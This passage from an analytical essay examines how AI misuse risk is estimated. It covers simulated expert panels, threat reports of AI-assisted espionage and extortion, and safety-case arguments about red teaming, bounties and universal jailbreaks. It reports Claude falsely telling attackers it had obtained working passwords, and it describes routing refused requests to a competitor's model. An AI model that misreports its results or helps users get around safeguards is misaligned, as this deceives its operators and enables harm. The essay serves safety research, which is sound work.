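This is about 30% of the true figure, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. Small errors in the probabilities can compound in the same way. If an attack has seven steps and an estimator understates each step's chance of success by 6%, the estimate of the overall chance is 35% too low. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but when SaferAI's simulated experts disagreed with people about quantities, they mostly erred in the same direction as one another.

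The simulated experts were also told in the prompt that an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones, so attackers should never do worse with the better AI. For some factors, they still predicted less uplift from the better AI. The human experts were mostly consistent, and seeing all the tasks side by side may have helped them, but one still gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI.

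### When a narrow range lowers the estimate

The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The human experts allowed for more extreme outcomes in their estimates of total harm as the AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen attackers use such systems. The simulated estimates showed no such pattern, and their uncertainty was lowest for the AI of late 2025.

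Too narrow a range can distort the central estimate as well as the uncertainty around it. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution whose average depends on its lowest value, most likely value and highest value:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose, as an invented baseline, that the most likely number of attacks is 100 a year, with a range of 50 to 600 and an average of 175. An estimator who thinks AI will help attackers might raise the most likely value to 120 but give a range of only 100 to 140, which makes the average 120. The modelled average then falls by almost a third, although the estimator expected an increase.

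Something like this happened in SaferAI's results. In two of the nine scenarios, one involving ransomware against large companies and the other state espionage, the AI of late 2025 appeared to lower the expected harm. The simulated experts had argued that the tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But SaferAI also found that the simulated experts had often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that AI hinders these attackers, even though part of the apparent reduction came from the change in ranges.

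### A different model gives a different answer

Simulated experts underestimated threats in SaferAI's comparison, but Lorenz and Fritz (2026) show in *Scalable Delphi* that this depends on the model. They repeated the ransomware study with one panel of five personas played by GPT-5.1 and another of five played by Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also contributed to SaferAI's study, so the two studies are not fully independent. The table gives the median estimates for an AI able to solve the hardest test task. The last row multiplies the two medians, which gives only a rough total.

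| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

GPT-5.1 estimated somewhat lower than the human experts, and Opus 4.1 far higher. After only two factors, the model panels' estimates differ nearly 19-fold. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, because both panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market. The reasons therefore give a reader little basis for judging which panel was more sensible.

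Changing the persona affected the estimates much less than changing the model. In the opening round, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per task between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 between models given the same persona. After the panels had seen a summary of everyone's views, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and using several models would represent the uncertainty more accurately.

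One disagreement between the models and the human experts came from an ambiguous question. A briefing sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do, but the question didn't specify whether to estimate the average among victims who paid or across all victims. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five personas in each model panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every starting estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

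$165,000 is 70% below $550,000, and the largest gap that SaferAI reported was also 70%. This may be a coincidence, since SaferAI used another model and different prompts. But the match is a reason to check for misread questions before concluding that simulated experts are too optimistic about crime.

Discussion made the error worse in one panel. Only one Opus 4.1 persona had read the question as intended, and it answered $575,000. After learning that its answer was an outlier, it cut its estimate to $275,000. Human groups can also talk a correct minority out of its view, but a panel that runs on one model is especially prone to this because its members are likely to make the same mistake.

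Lorenz and Fritz could find the cause because they had a record of the models' reasoning and could rerun the study cheaply. The GPT-5.1 version took about 11 minutes and cost $11. The best argument for simulated experts may be that, even if their estimates are unreliable, a quick trial run could expose an ambiguous question before nine people spend eight weeks answering it.

### Who is closer to the truth?

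None of these comparisons shows that the human estimates were right. Nobody knows how many criminal groups would use a given AI model, and SaferAI has not yet tested its models against records of real incidents. If nine people estimate 30 attackers and a model estimates 175, at least one of the estimates is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Human panels also disagree with each other. Lorenz and Fritz reran an earlier study led by Malcolm Murray, in which two groups of experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware with AI help. The groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, but GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0. How good a substitute the model seems therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

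Experts don't have a strong record either on questions about AI that have since been settled. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial described earlier. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities. These risk estimates can't be checked, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that the participants did not expect these capabilities before 2030, although models already had some of them. Experts overestimated novices in one case and underestimated models in the other, so there is no simple correction to apply to their estimates.

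Researchers can test models and experts on questions with known answers, as *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) does for an early stage of security risk analysis. A model with extra training for the task was right 90% of the time, a general-purpose model was right 52.5% of the time, and seven human experts ranged from 60% to 100%. The models are now old, but testing against known answers gives a clear result, which comparing opinions cannot do.

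Lorenz and Fritz applied the same idea to their panels by hiding one AI agent's score on a hacking test and asking the panels to estimate it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean. This is good evidence that models can use what they know about AI systems to fill in a missing number. On one of the tests, though, the largest error came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent whose score the panel was given. Threat estimates for future AI have the same difficulty, because they go beyond anything in the data, and they also require knowledge of criminals, which hacking scores don't supply.

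The panels' stated ranges were less reliable than their best guesses and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor (2026) similarly concludes that models' statements of uncertainty need statistical correction before anyone bases decisions on them. That correction requires a set of known answers, which is missing for the number of attackers.

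Better estimates of each factor might still not produce a good estimate of total damage. In the comments on SaferAI's summary, one reader argued that experts would do better if asked to estimate that total directly. Attackers make more attempts when a crime becomes profitable, and defenders spend more on protection when losses rise. SaferAI's formula leaves out both reactions because it treats the factors as independent and holds defences fixed. An expert estimating the total could allow for them.

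SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. Multiplying separate factors also shows where the risk comes from, which helps in choosing a defence. The reader answered that experts who agree on every factor but not on the total must disagree with the formula, and that a single calculated figure hides this. Both points seem right, and together they favour asking experts for the total as well as the factors. A large mismatch between their total and the calculated one would then suggest that the formula had left something out. SaferAI hopes to do this in future, but says that the time and cost of human experts have prevented it so far.

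## How do the predictions compare with recorded misuse?

SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against real incidents, but AI developers and security companies now publish threat reports on the misuse they detect, which allow some rough comparisons. Few evaluators had predicted what a particular kind of attacker would do, so these comparisons mostly test the assumptions behind evaluations and only occasionally test a forecast.

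### Four cases

The first case below comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the others come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it.

| Who | What they sought | What AI did | What people decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
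| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Intelligence from companies and governments | 80–90% of the tactical work | Targets, when to attack, what to take | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Suspected Russian state group, 2026 | Intelligence on Ukraine and drone technology | Much of the tool-building, deception and theft | Each target, changes to the AI's instructions | Over 20 organisations targeted, email stolen from at least eight |
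| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Money | Nearly all the work in one large theft | General goals | Data stolen from about 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts |
| Researcher outside the US, 2026 | Knowledge of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Help with planning, data analysis and editing | The research programme | Research still at a very early stage |

People chose what to pursue in all four cases, but the hackers left many smaller choices to the model. In one theft by the Chinese group, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic on an earlier extortion case in which the criminal let Claude decide which data to steal and help set the ransom. If a real attacker lets a model choose the next step, a test in which a model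 does the same is a fair imitation in that respect, even if a human would choose differently. Such a test is much less useful for learning how people pick their targets.

### Where evaluations were right and wrong

Anthropic correctly predicted that models' hacking abilities would keep improving, but writes that the speed of the change stood out in the Chinese campaign. It apparently expected slower improvement, though it gives no earlier figure to show how much slower.

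The campaign also helps answer the question of whether 2025 models could have done more as agents than as chatbots, which RAND's two cyber studies left open. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, the month RAND's trial began. While RAND's participants struggled with chatbots, the Chinese group used models from the same period as agents to break into real organisations. The trial therefore probably understated what skilled attackers could already do. Its results may still hold for novices, because Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

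AI agents have falsely reported success both in testing and in a real attack. Claude sometimes told the Chinese operators it had obtained working passwords when it had not, so they had to check its claims. A month after Anthropic published this, Lin and colleagues reported that their ARTEMIS agents had made the same kind of mistake on a university network. SaferAI's simulated experts were therefore right that AI could mislead skilled attackers. Their estimate that it would reduce the harm from state espionage looks more doubtful, but one campaign can't refute an estimate of average harm, and nobody knows how many breaches the same team would have achieved without AI.

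The simulations matched the Russian case less well. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. Claude Opus 4.6 had imitated APT29 with the highest precision of any group in *Synthetic APTs*, three months before Anthropic published the case. The real attackers relied on deceiving people to gain access and on custom malware, which they had AI agents rebuild whenever security products detected it. The simulated groups did little of either, so a defender who had trained only against the APT29 persona would have had little practice against these methods.

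The start-up Magic's threat model of a talented computer science undergraduate with a $1 million computing budget is one of the better matches, though only a partial one. Anthropic identified two members of another Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. The group targeted about fifty organisations and found several previously unknown weaknesses in a major security product. But one of the two students had already interned at a security company, and Anthropic doesn't report what the group spent.

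In biology, the evaluations were roughly right about the models, but the safeguards were designed with different users in mind. Anthropic says its 2025 tests put Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two other models of that period, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates the help was mainly clerical. That estimate is consistent with the prediction but doesn't independently confirm it, because Anthropic made both judgments and based the second partly on what it already believed about the models.

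Anthropic designed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but all five of its published biology cases involve working scientists, several with links to state programmes. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, so they are not confirmed attackers. They did have training that participants in the largest laboratory trial lacked, so the trial's results can't be used to estimate how much a model would help them. One customer of an unauthorised reseller used the newer Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. An uplift study of novices would not have measured this time saving.

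### Ordinary tools and accomplices

Many evaluations test one model in one scaffold, but real attackers also use whatever other tools and help they find useful. This is the best supported of the suspected blind spots. The Chinese state group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools and seems to have passed its access on to other teams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers combining AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes using different models for different parts of an operation.

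Switching models matters most for tests of refusals. The operators of one platform for life scientists sent a competitor's model the biology requests that Claude would refuse. A test of Claude alone would correctly record a refusal, but the user would still get an answer.

In influence campaigns, who distributes the material can matter more than the model that writes it. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles that Anthropic found had drawn little visible response. Campaigns reached the largest real audiences when state radio and television carried their material. Anthropic's manipulation test didn't require the model to find an audience, because it supplied simulated targets. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic stopped some campaigns early.

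In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and gained access to at least 14 of them. The hacktivist also built a search engine that looked through stolen data for people linked to a political movement. This case shows that one person can now run a large campaign, but it doesn't confirm RAND's conclusion about novices with agents, because Anthropic does not establish how skilled the hacktivist was beforehand.

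Attackers are also changing how they use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described attackers adding AI to their existing methods, including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia. By 2026, the Russian group had gone further and built much of its operation around AI agents. A single-model test is a poor imitation of attackers who add AI to existing methods, and a somewhat better imitation of an operation built around agents.

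### Easy targets and adequate methods

If attackers mostly look for easy targets, a test on a hardened network may be a poor predictor of the harm they will do. The ShinyHunters affiliates looked for easy targets by searching at enormous scale for passwords and access keys that companies had left exposed, and most of their intrusions started from already compromised credentials. One affiliate went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. AISI's Zero Energy test gave models no login details, so in that respect it was harder than what these criminals usually faced.

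Google's findings from November 2026 are similar. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent. The system analyzed software updates to identify the weaknesses they fixed, then attacked computers without those updates, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

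In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in real targets without human help, CyberInsider reported. The November case does not contradict this, because exploit_agent worked on weaknesses that developers had already found. The statement also described only what Google had seen so far, so even a clear counterexample would not have made it a failed prediction.

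The Russian spy group targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers for what they knew, and it broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach some of them. Easier targets would have been no use to it, but it still used mostly familiar methods. Spies therefore seem to fit the prediction that attackers use adequate methods, but not the prediction that they choose easy targets.

The rule about methods also has exceptions. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in common website software to enter at least four sites. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals planning a mass attack based on an unknown weakness that they had probably found with AI. An evaluator who leaves out new weaknesses because criminals rarely use them would miss both cases. AI may make such attacks more common by reducing the work involved, and Anthropic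 expects cheaper attacks to make more victims worth targeting.

### Money and risk

A simulated attacker stops when its budget runs out, but Anthropic's cases contain plenty of evidence that real attackers persist, partly for money. One Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single company's data. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted.

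Other attackers persisted for different reasons, such as the hacktivist's political aims. The same Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, but never succeeded. People running the platform for life scientists returned within days of Anthropic's ban. An evaluator who stops after a few failures, or treats a banned account as the end of an attack, would underestimate these attackers.

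Token prices also don't limit how long an attacker can persist with stolen access, because someone else pays. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access to AI models, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's access for about three weeks.

The evidence that fear of getting caught restrains attackers is weak. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of their own server and sold stolen payment cards from a website whose name imitated the French national police. Otto reports that the tools Google found give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. Perhaps the attackers judged the risk of arrest to be low, as they might if they lived somewhere they were unlikely to be prosecuted. The laboratory studies of attackers' biases can't show whether fear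 of getting caught restrains attackers, because their participants had permission to attack.

Threat reports contain almost no evidence about why attackers stop, because most published cases end when a company bans the accounts. CyberInsider mentions a China-linked group that never got beyond trying to build an AI agent for reconnaissance, but gives no reason. People who gave up after a refusal may be very common, but they would rarely attract an investigation.

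### Which cases become public

Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases can show that a kind of misuse has happened, but not how often. Even if every published case involved agents, most criminals might still be using AI to write emails.

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches for the victims, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. It says the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. This is compatible with Anthropic's cases if heavy use of AI was rare, or if attackers used AI to exploit those same failures. Investigators who see only the damage may also be unable to tell whether a model helped.

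The reports are also biased toward attackers who get caught. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the analysis leaves out anyone who avoided both. Attackers are therefore probably more careful on average than those in the reports, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the police-themed website. Choosing cases for novelty probably also makes attackers look more dependent on AI than they usually are.

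Companies also have an interest in what they publish, since a report of a disrupted attack shows that the developer is watchful and advertises how capable its model is. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, and it points to their safeguards. Good safeguards could explain that result, but so could undetected misuse. Outside confirmation helps where it exists. For example, Microsoft described part of the Russian group's campaign in July 2026, before Anthropic's report came out.

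Developers may see nothing when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. Anthropic's report describes one Chinese military researcher who used Claude and had also connected targeting software to a self-hosted model. Anthropic knows about the self-hosted model only because of the Claude account. Google discovered the planned mass attack of May 2026 by analysing the criminals' code, which had features typical of a model's writing, including an invented severity score. Google is confident that the criminals used AI and doubts that it was Gemini, but does not name the model. If criminals removed such features from their code, their use of AI would be harder to detect this way, and the attack might be recorded as ordinary crime.

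## Where do errors about attackers enter a safety case?

Threat reports describe past misuse, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model before any misuse occurs. A safety case for that decision usually relies on one of two arguments, and both depend on assumptions about attackers. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not give dangerous help even with its safeguards removed. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could give such help, but claims that the safeguards make it too difficult to obtain.

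### If the model can't help

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer describes a threat, such as a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks tasks that stand in for the attack and sets a threshold, here the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice". If the model can't raise the non-expert to that level, the developer concludes that this threat adds no unacceptable risk.

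Nobody can test every attack, so Goemans and colleagues advise testing at least the easiest ones. They reason that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning can fail because a beginner may be unable to act on advice that a trained scientist, like those in Anthropic's biology cases, could use immediately.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that people in a study may be less motivated than real attackers. If the apprentices don't try hard, the threshold based on their performance will be too low and the model may cause a false alarm. If the non-experts with AI access don't try hard, their scores will be too low and the model will look safer than it is.

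The template also allows for less elicitation when the attacker is less sophisticated. RAND's success with simple prompts and Claude Code suggests that this had become risky by 2026. An evaluator who assumes that amateurs are bad at elicitation may underestimate what amateurs can now get from ordinary software.

In a safety case, a "defeater" is a reason for doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts about a claim, about the evidence for it, and about the inference from the evidence to the claim. Errors about attackers mostly affect the inference. Even if a model did fail every task, the conclusion can still be wrong because attackers would have taken a different route.

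Inability arguments are also becoming harder to make. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so the case for releasing it has to rely on safeguards. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic in effect uses both arguments for Mythos 5.1. It judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and it relies on safeguards to prevent that. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

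### What it costs to get past the safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a safeguards argument for a hypothetical developer. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means that such a person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument has five steps:

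1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would ask at each stage.
2. A red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards, and records how long each red-teamer takes.
3. Experts estimate a time-cost curve, which gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time. They do this for a world without the model and for a world with an unprotected version.
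4. They also estimate the "willingness to pay", which here means how much time different novices would invest before giving up.
5. The developer adds the red team's delays to the curve for the unprotected model and calculates the remaining risk.

In each scenario, the risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how novices differ in the time they will invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all of them. The model's contribution is R with the protected model minus R with no model at all.

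Safeguards enter through p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. The red team's results supply E(r), the extra time needed to get the same r answers past the safeguards. The novice then reaches the same chance of success later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice makes five requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 100 of them. Without safeguards, the 100 requests take 20 days. If the red team needed an extra 40 days to get the same answers, the novice reaches the 10% chance on day 60. Safeguards lower the risk because fewer novices will keep trying for that long. If half of novices would keep trying for 20 days but only a tenth would for 60, the share who reach the 10% chance falls by 80%.

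Now suppose the red team was slow and a real novice would need only 10 extra days. The novice would reach the same point on day 30. If a third of novices would last that long, more than three times as many people would get there as the developer had estimated. How much an error about attackers' skill matters therefore depends on their persistence, which the developer also has to guess.

### Would attackers make these requests?

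Clymer and colleagues' example supports its choice of requests only with expert assessment. They suggest also using human uplift studies, and hiding the requests from the team that builds the safeguards so that it can't tailor the safeguards to them.

If the list leaves out a request that would pass the safeguards easily, the estimated risk will be too low. The wording of the requests also affects the estimate. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, attacks on one well-guarded model failed more often when the instructions named a specific, severe harm than when they named a broad one. A developer who tests only blatant requests could therefore overestimate how well its safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues reduce this problem by letting red-teamers rephrase a request or split it up, as long as they obtain the same information.

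A model attacker doesn't fix a bad list of requests, because it tries only what is on the list. Using a model to write the list could make the omissions worse if it draws only on published material. It could also add requests that experts overlooked, so the safest use is probably to have the model extend a list written by people.

Unrepresentative requests can also make the risk look too high. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic's automated red team succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts to get Claude Fable 5 to carry out offensive cyber tasks, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the tasks were mostly simple and "not representative of real cyber usage", and that it had not yet seen an attack succeed on more complex and realistic ones. The 5.4% may overstate how often a criminal would get useful help, although a criminal might need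 only a few simple tasks done.

An even earlier assumption is that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route. Anthropic's recorded cases cast doubt on this for its own models, as does its judgment that a later model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. A red team that perfectly imitated novices would not measure how much help those actors could get.

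### A model in place of the red team

The safeguards argument depends on red-teamers being more competent on average than novice attackers, at least as well resourced, and well motivated. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe hires contractors for their skill, pays them bonuses for getting past safeguards, and removes those who do much worse than the rest. It also offers a public bounty to anyone who gets past the safeguards.

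**Competence.** A trained model probably meets the standard of beating the average novice. GPT-Red did far better than contestants competing for prize money, who would presumably do better than most novices. But that contest tested prompt injection, while the safeguards argument concerns users who seek forbidden answers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had trained GPT-Red less on getting forbidden answers. By September it was using GPT-Red to write such attacks for its tests of GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed.

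An AI attacker that beats the average human is also not enough if a few humans are much faster than the rest. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a distribution that reflects differences between red-teamers. Ten copies of one model would probably produce ten similar curves. The developer would then miss the unusual person who finds a way through in an afternoon, and would underestimate the risk. This is a realistic worry, since training made Tava's attackers less varied. Several separately trained attackers, or a mixture of people and models, should give a more realistic spread.

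The risk calculation needs the number of days a novice would spend, but evaluations measure a model's effort in tokens or attempts. On the practice site Crucible, automated attacks took longer to succeed than manual ones and involved far more attempts. A developer who treated a model's working time as a novice's could overestimate or underestimate the days needed. Counting attempts instead would help only if the developer knew how many a novice makes in a day.

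**Resources.** Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to have everything a novice could use, including the internet, other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. A model in a closed test has few of these, but it may have other advantages. OpenAI limited GPT-Red's number of queries and let it change only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. But GPT-Red sometimes saw everything the defender did after an attack, and often the probability the defender had assigned to each word. An outsider would rarely have such detailed feedback. The restrictions lower the risk estimate and the feedback raises it, so there is no simple answer to whether GPT-Red was as well resourced as a real attacker.

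**Motivation.** Clymer and colleagues worry that human red-teamers may get bored or own shares in the developer. A model has neither problem, but it may refuse the task, and it stops when its budget runs out. Judging whether the red team tried hard enough therefore means judging how well the model was elicited, and the person who sets its budget may want to release the model being tested. A contractor can earn a bonus for embarrassing the developer, but with a model the developer has to build that pressure into the attacker's training or budget.

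Developers also differ in whether they train on the attacks that red teaming finds. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' account doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except to patch a weakness, because the safeguards might learn to stop only that red team. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, and it also used attacks found by automated red teaming to improve the safety system around GPT-5.6. This makes the models safer, but a later test with the same attacker would underestimate the remaining risk. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore took half of the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that had not supplied training data. This is a sensible check, though a new attacker's attacks can still be much like the old one's.

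People are hardest to replace in the part of the argument about account bans. Clymer and colleagues add the delay that a ban would cause to each main red-teamer's time, rather than actually banning them. A separate red team measures that delay by trying to get around identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that the testers can't use. Neither a model nor a law-abiding contractor can show how quickly a criminal would buy a stolen account. Recorded misuse suggests that it can be quick, since the people behind the platform for life scientists returned within days of a ban. If experts assume that bans cause long delays, the estimated risk will be too low.

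### Assumptions the red team can't test

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk calculation and admit that some are false. Each could make the estimate too low, and earlier sections contain evidence relevant to all six.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks | An agent does the work in hours | Claude Code solved each of RAND's challenges in under an hour |
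| The number of attempts is fixed | AI lets one person try far more often | One hacktivist attacked 42 organisations |
| Attempts are independent | An attacker shares a method that works | One contestant's attacks worked on nine models |
| AI affects risk only through the time needed | AI also makes people more willing to continue | RAND's trial suggested this but did not establish it |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards | They take refused requests elsewhere | The life-science platform sent them to a competitor's model |
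| Extra requests in a day don't help | A user automates the work | The Chinese state group automated 80–90% of its tactical work |

Most of this evidence comes from cyberattacks, where the assumptions are least plausible. Someone doing laboratory work still has to wait for cells to grow, so the two-week minimum is more reasonable there. The fifth assumption could also fail in the other direction, if novices give up as soon as a model refuses.

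Clymer and colleagues answer that developers can make every assumption conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. For example, a developer can set the number of useful requests per day at the highest level that experts consider plausible. This works if the true number is no higher than the experts' limit. Replacing the red team with a model wouldn't help check that limit, since the red team doesn't supply it. Replacing the experts with models could make the limit less reliable, since two panels of simulated experts disagreed widely about the number of attacks.

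Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden developers for no benefit. They call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and advise particular care when the conclusion depends on the model's details.

### Can anyone justify the assumptions?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* that many of the assumptions behind AI evaluations can't currently be justified. They say that evaluating any existing model assumes that evaluators have considered all the relevant routes to harm, that their tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that their elicitation was adequate. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend such assumptions, have outside experts review the defence, and halt development if it is inadequate.

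Their objection is strongest for AI systems that might cause harm on their own. For misuse by people, they concede that the assumptions may be justifiable, because evaluators only have to do better than human attackers. Evaluators can give themselves an advantage by using a helpful-only model or retraining the model, while the public has only monitored access.

In a follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart add that current evaluations don't meet this standard even for misuse. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software weakness, but with a new scaffold exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. They also point out that evaluators lose their advantage over attackers if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and may never have had an advantage over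 a government.

For novices using a protected model, the objection seems right about routes to harm but less convincing about skill. A developer can measure whether its red team beats a sample of novices, but it has no comparable test for whether the experts have thought of every route to harm. Clymer and colleagues cover only novices, so the risk from governments needs a separate argument.

#### Giving the red team an advantage

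Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that a bad actor might put in much more effort than the developer's red team. To compensate, it recommends giving red-teamers full knowledge of the safeguards or weakening the safeguards during the test. It is easy to give a simulated attacker such advantages, as with GPT-Red's view of the defender.

A red team's inside knowledge can make up for having less time than real attackers, but it helps less with attacks the team hasn't thought of. A team that knows every detail of a filter may still not think of taking half its questions to another company's model. It is also unclear how many weeks of work a given amount of knowledge can replace. Methods for turning red-team tests into a number that could settle a release decision are underdeveloped, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

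#### Leaving a margin

Developers can also require a margin of safety between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes measuring this margin by testing the model on easier versions of a dangerous task. If the model succeeds only on the easier versions, the margin is the difference in difficulty between them and the real task. The paper assumes red teams will miss the best scaffold, and the margin is meant to cover what they miss.

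The margin therefore has to be larger than the likely error. Changing the scaffold nearly tripled GPT-5's score on the university network, and Barnett and Thiergart give an example of a 14-fold improvement. A margin that looks large compared with normal variation between test runs could disappear when someone publishes a better scaffold. It also gives little protection against an attack route that the tests never covered, since nobody knows how far the model is from succeeding with that route.

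#### Testing after release

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing the model for as long as it is in use, partly because far more people can look for weaknesses once it is deployed. The developer commits to correcting any dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary.

To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate the worst case, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards for practically any request. With their example values, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit because novices still need time to carry out their plans, which leaves two months to spare.

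This reply suits slow threats. A monthly correction would not have helped the company whose cloud systems a ShinyHunters affiliate took over within hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. The reply also depends on the developer acting, and Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives against extreme responses such as withdrawing a model from the market.

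#### Paying outsiders

A bounty brings in people with different habits and no stake in the release, which copies of one model are least able to provide. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues also buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. This is a good test of what attackers can get because it uses the same market.

Anthropic ran a bounty on Claude Fable 5's safeguards that lasted over 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported in June 2026. Anthropic expected attackers to be motivated, since some could profit from cyberattacks. About a dozen people working for two weeks each would put in 1,000 hours, and Clymer and colleagues count two weeks as the minimum for a single attempt. If searchers found a universal jailbreak once per 1,000 hours on average, a search of that length would still find none about 37% of the time (e⁻¹). The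 result is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, but a large population of attackers could put in many times as many hours.

### What developers disclose

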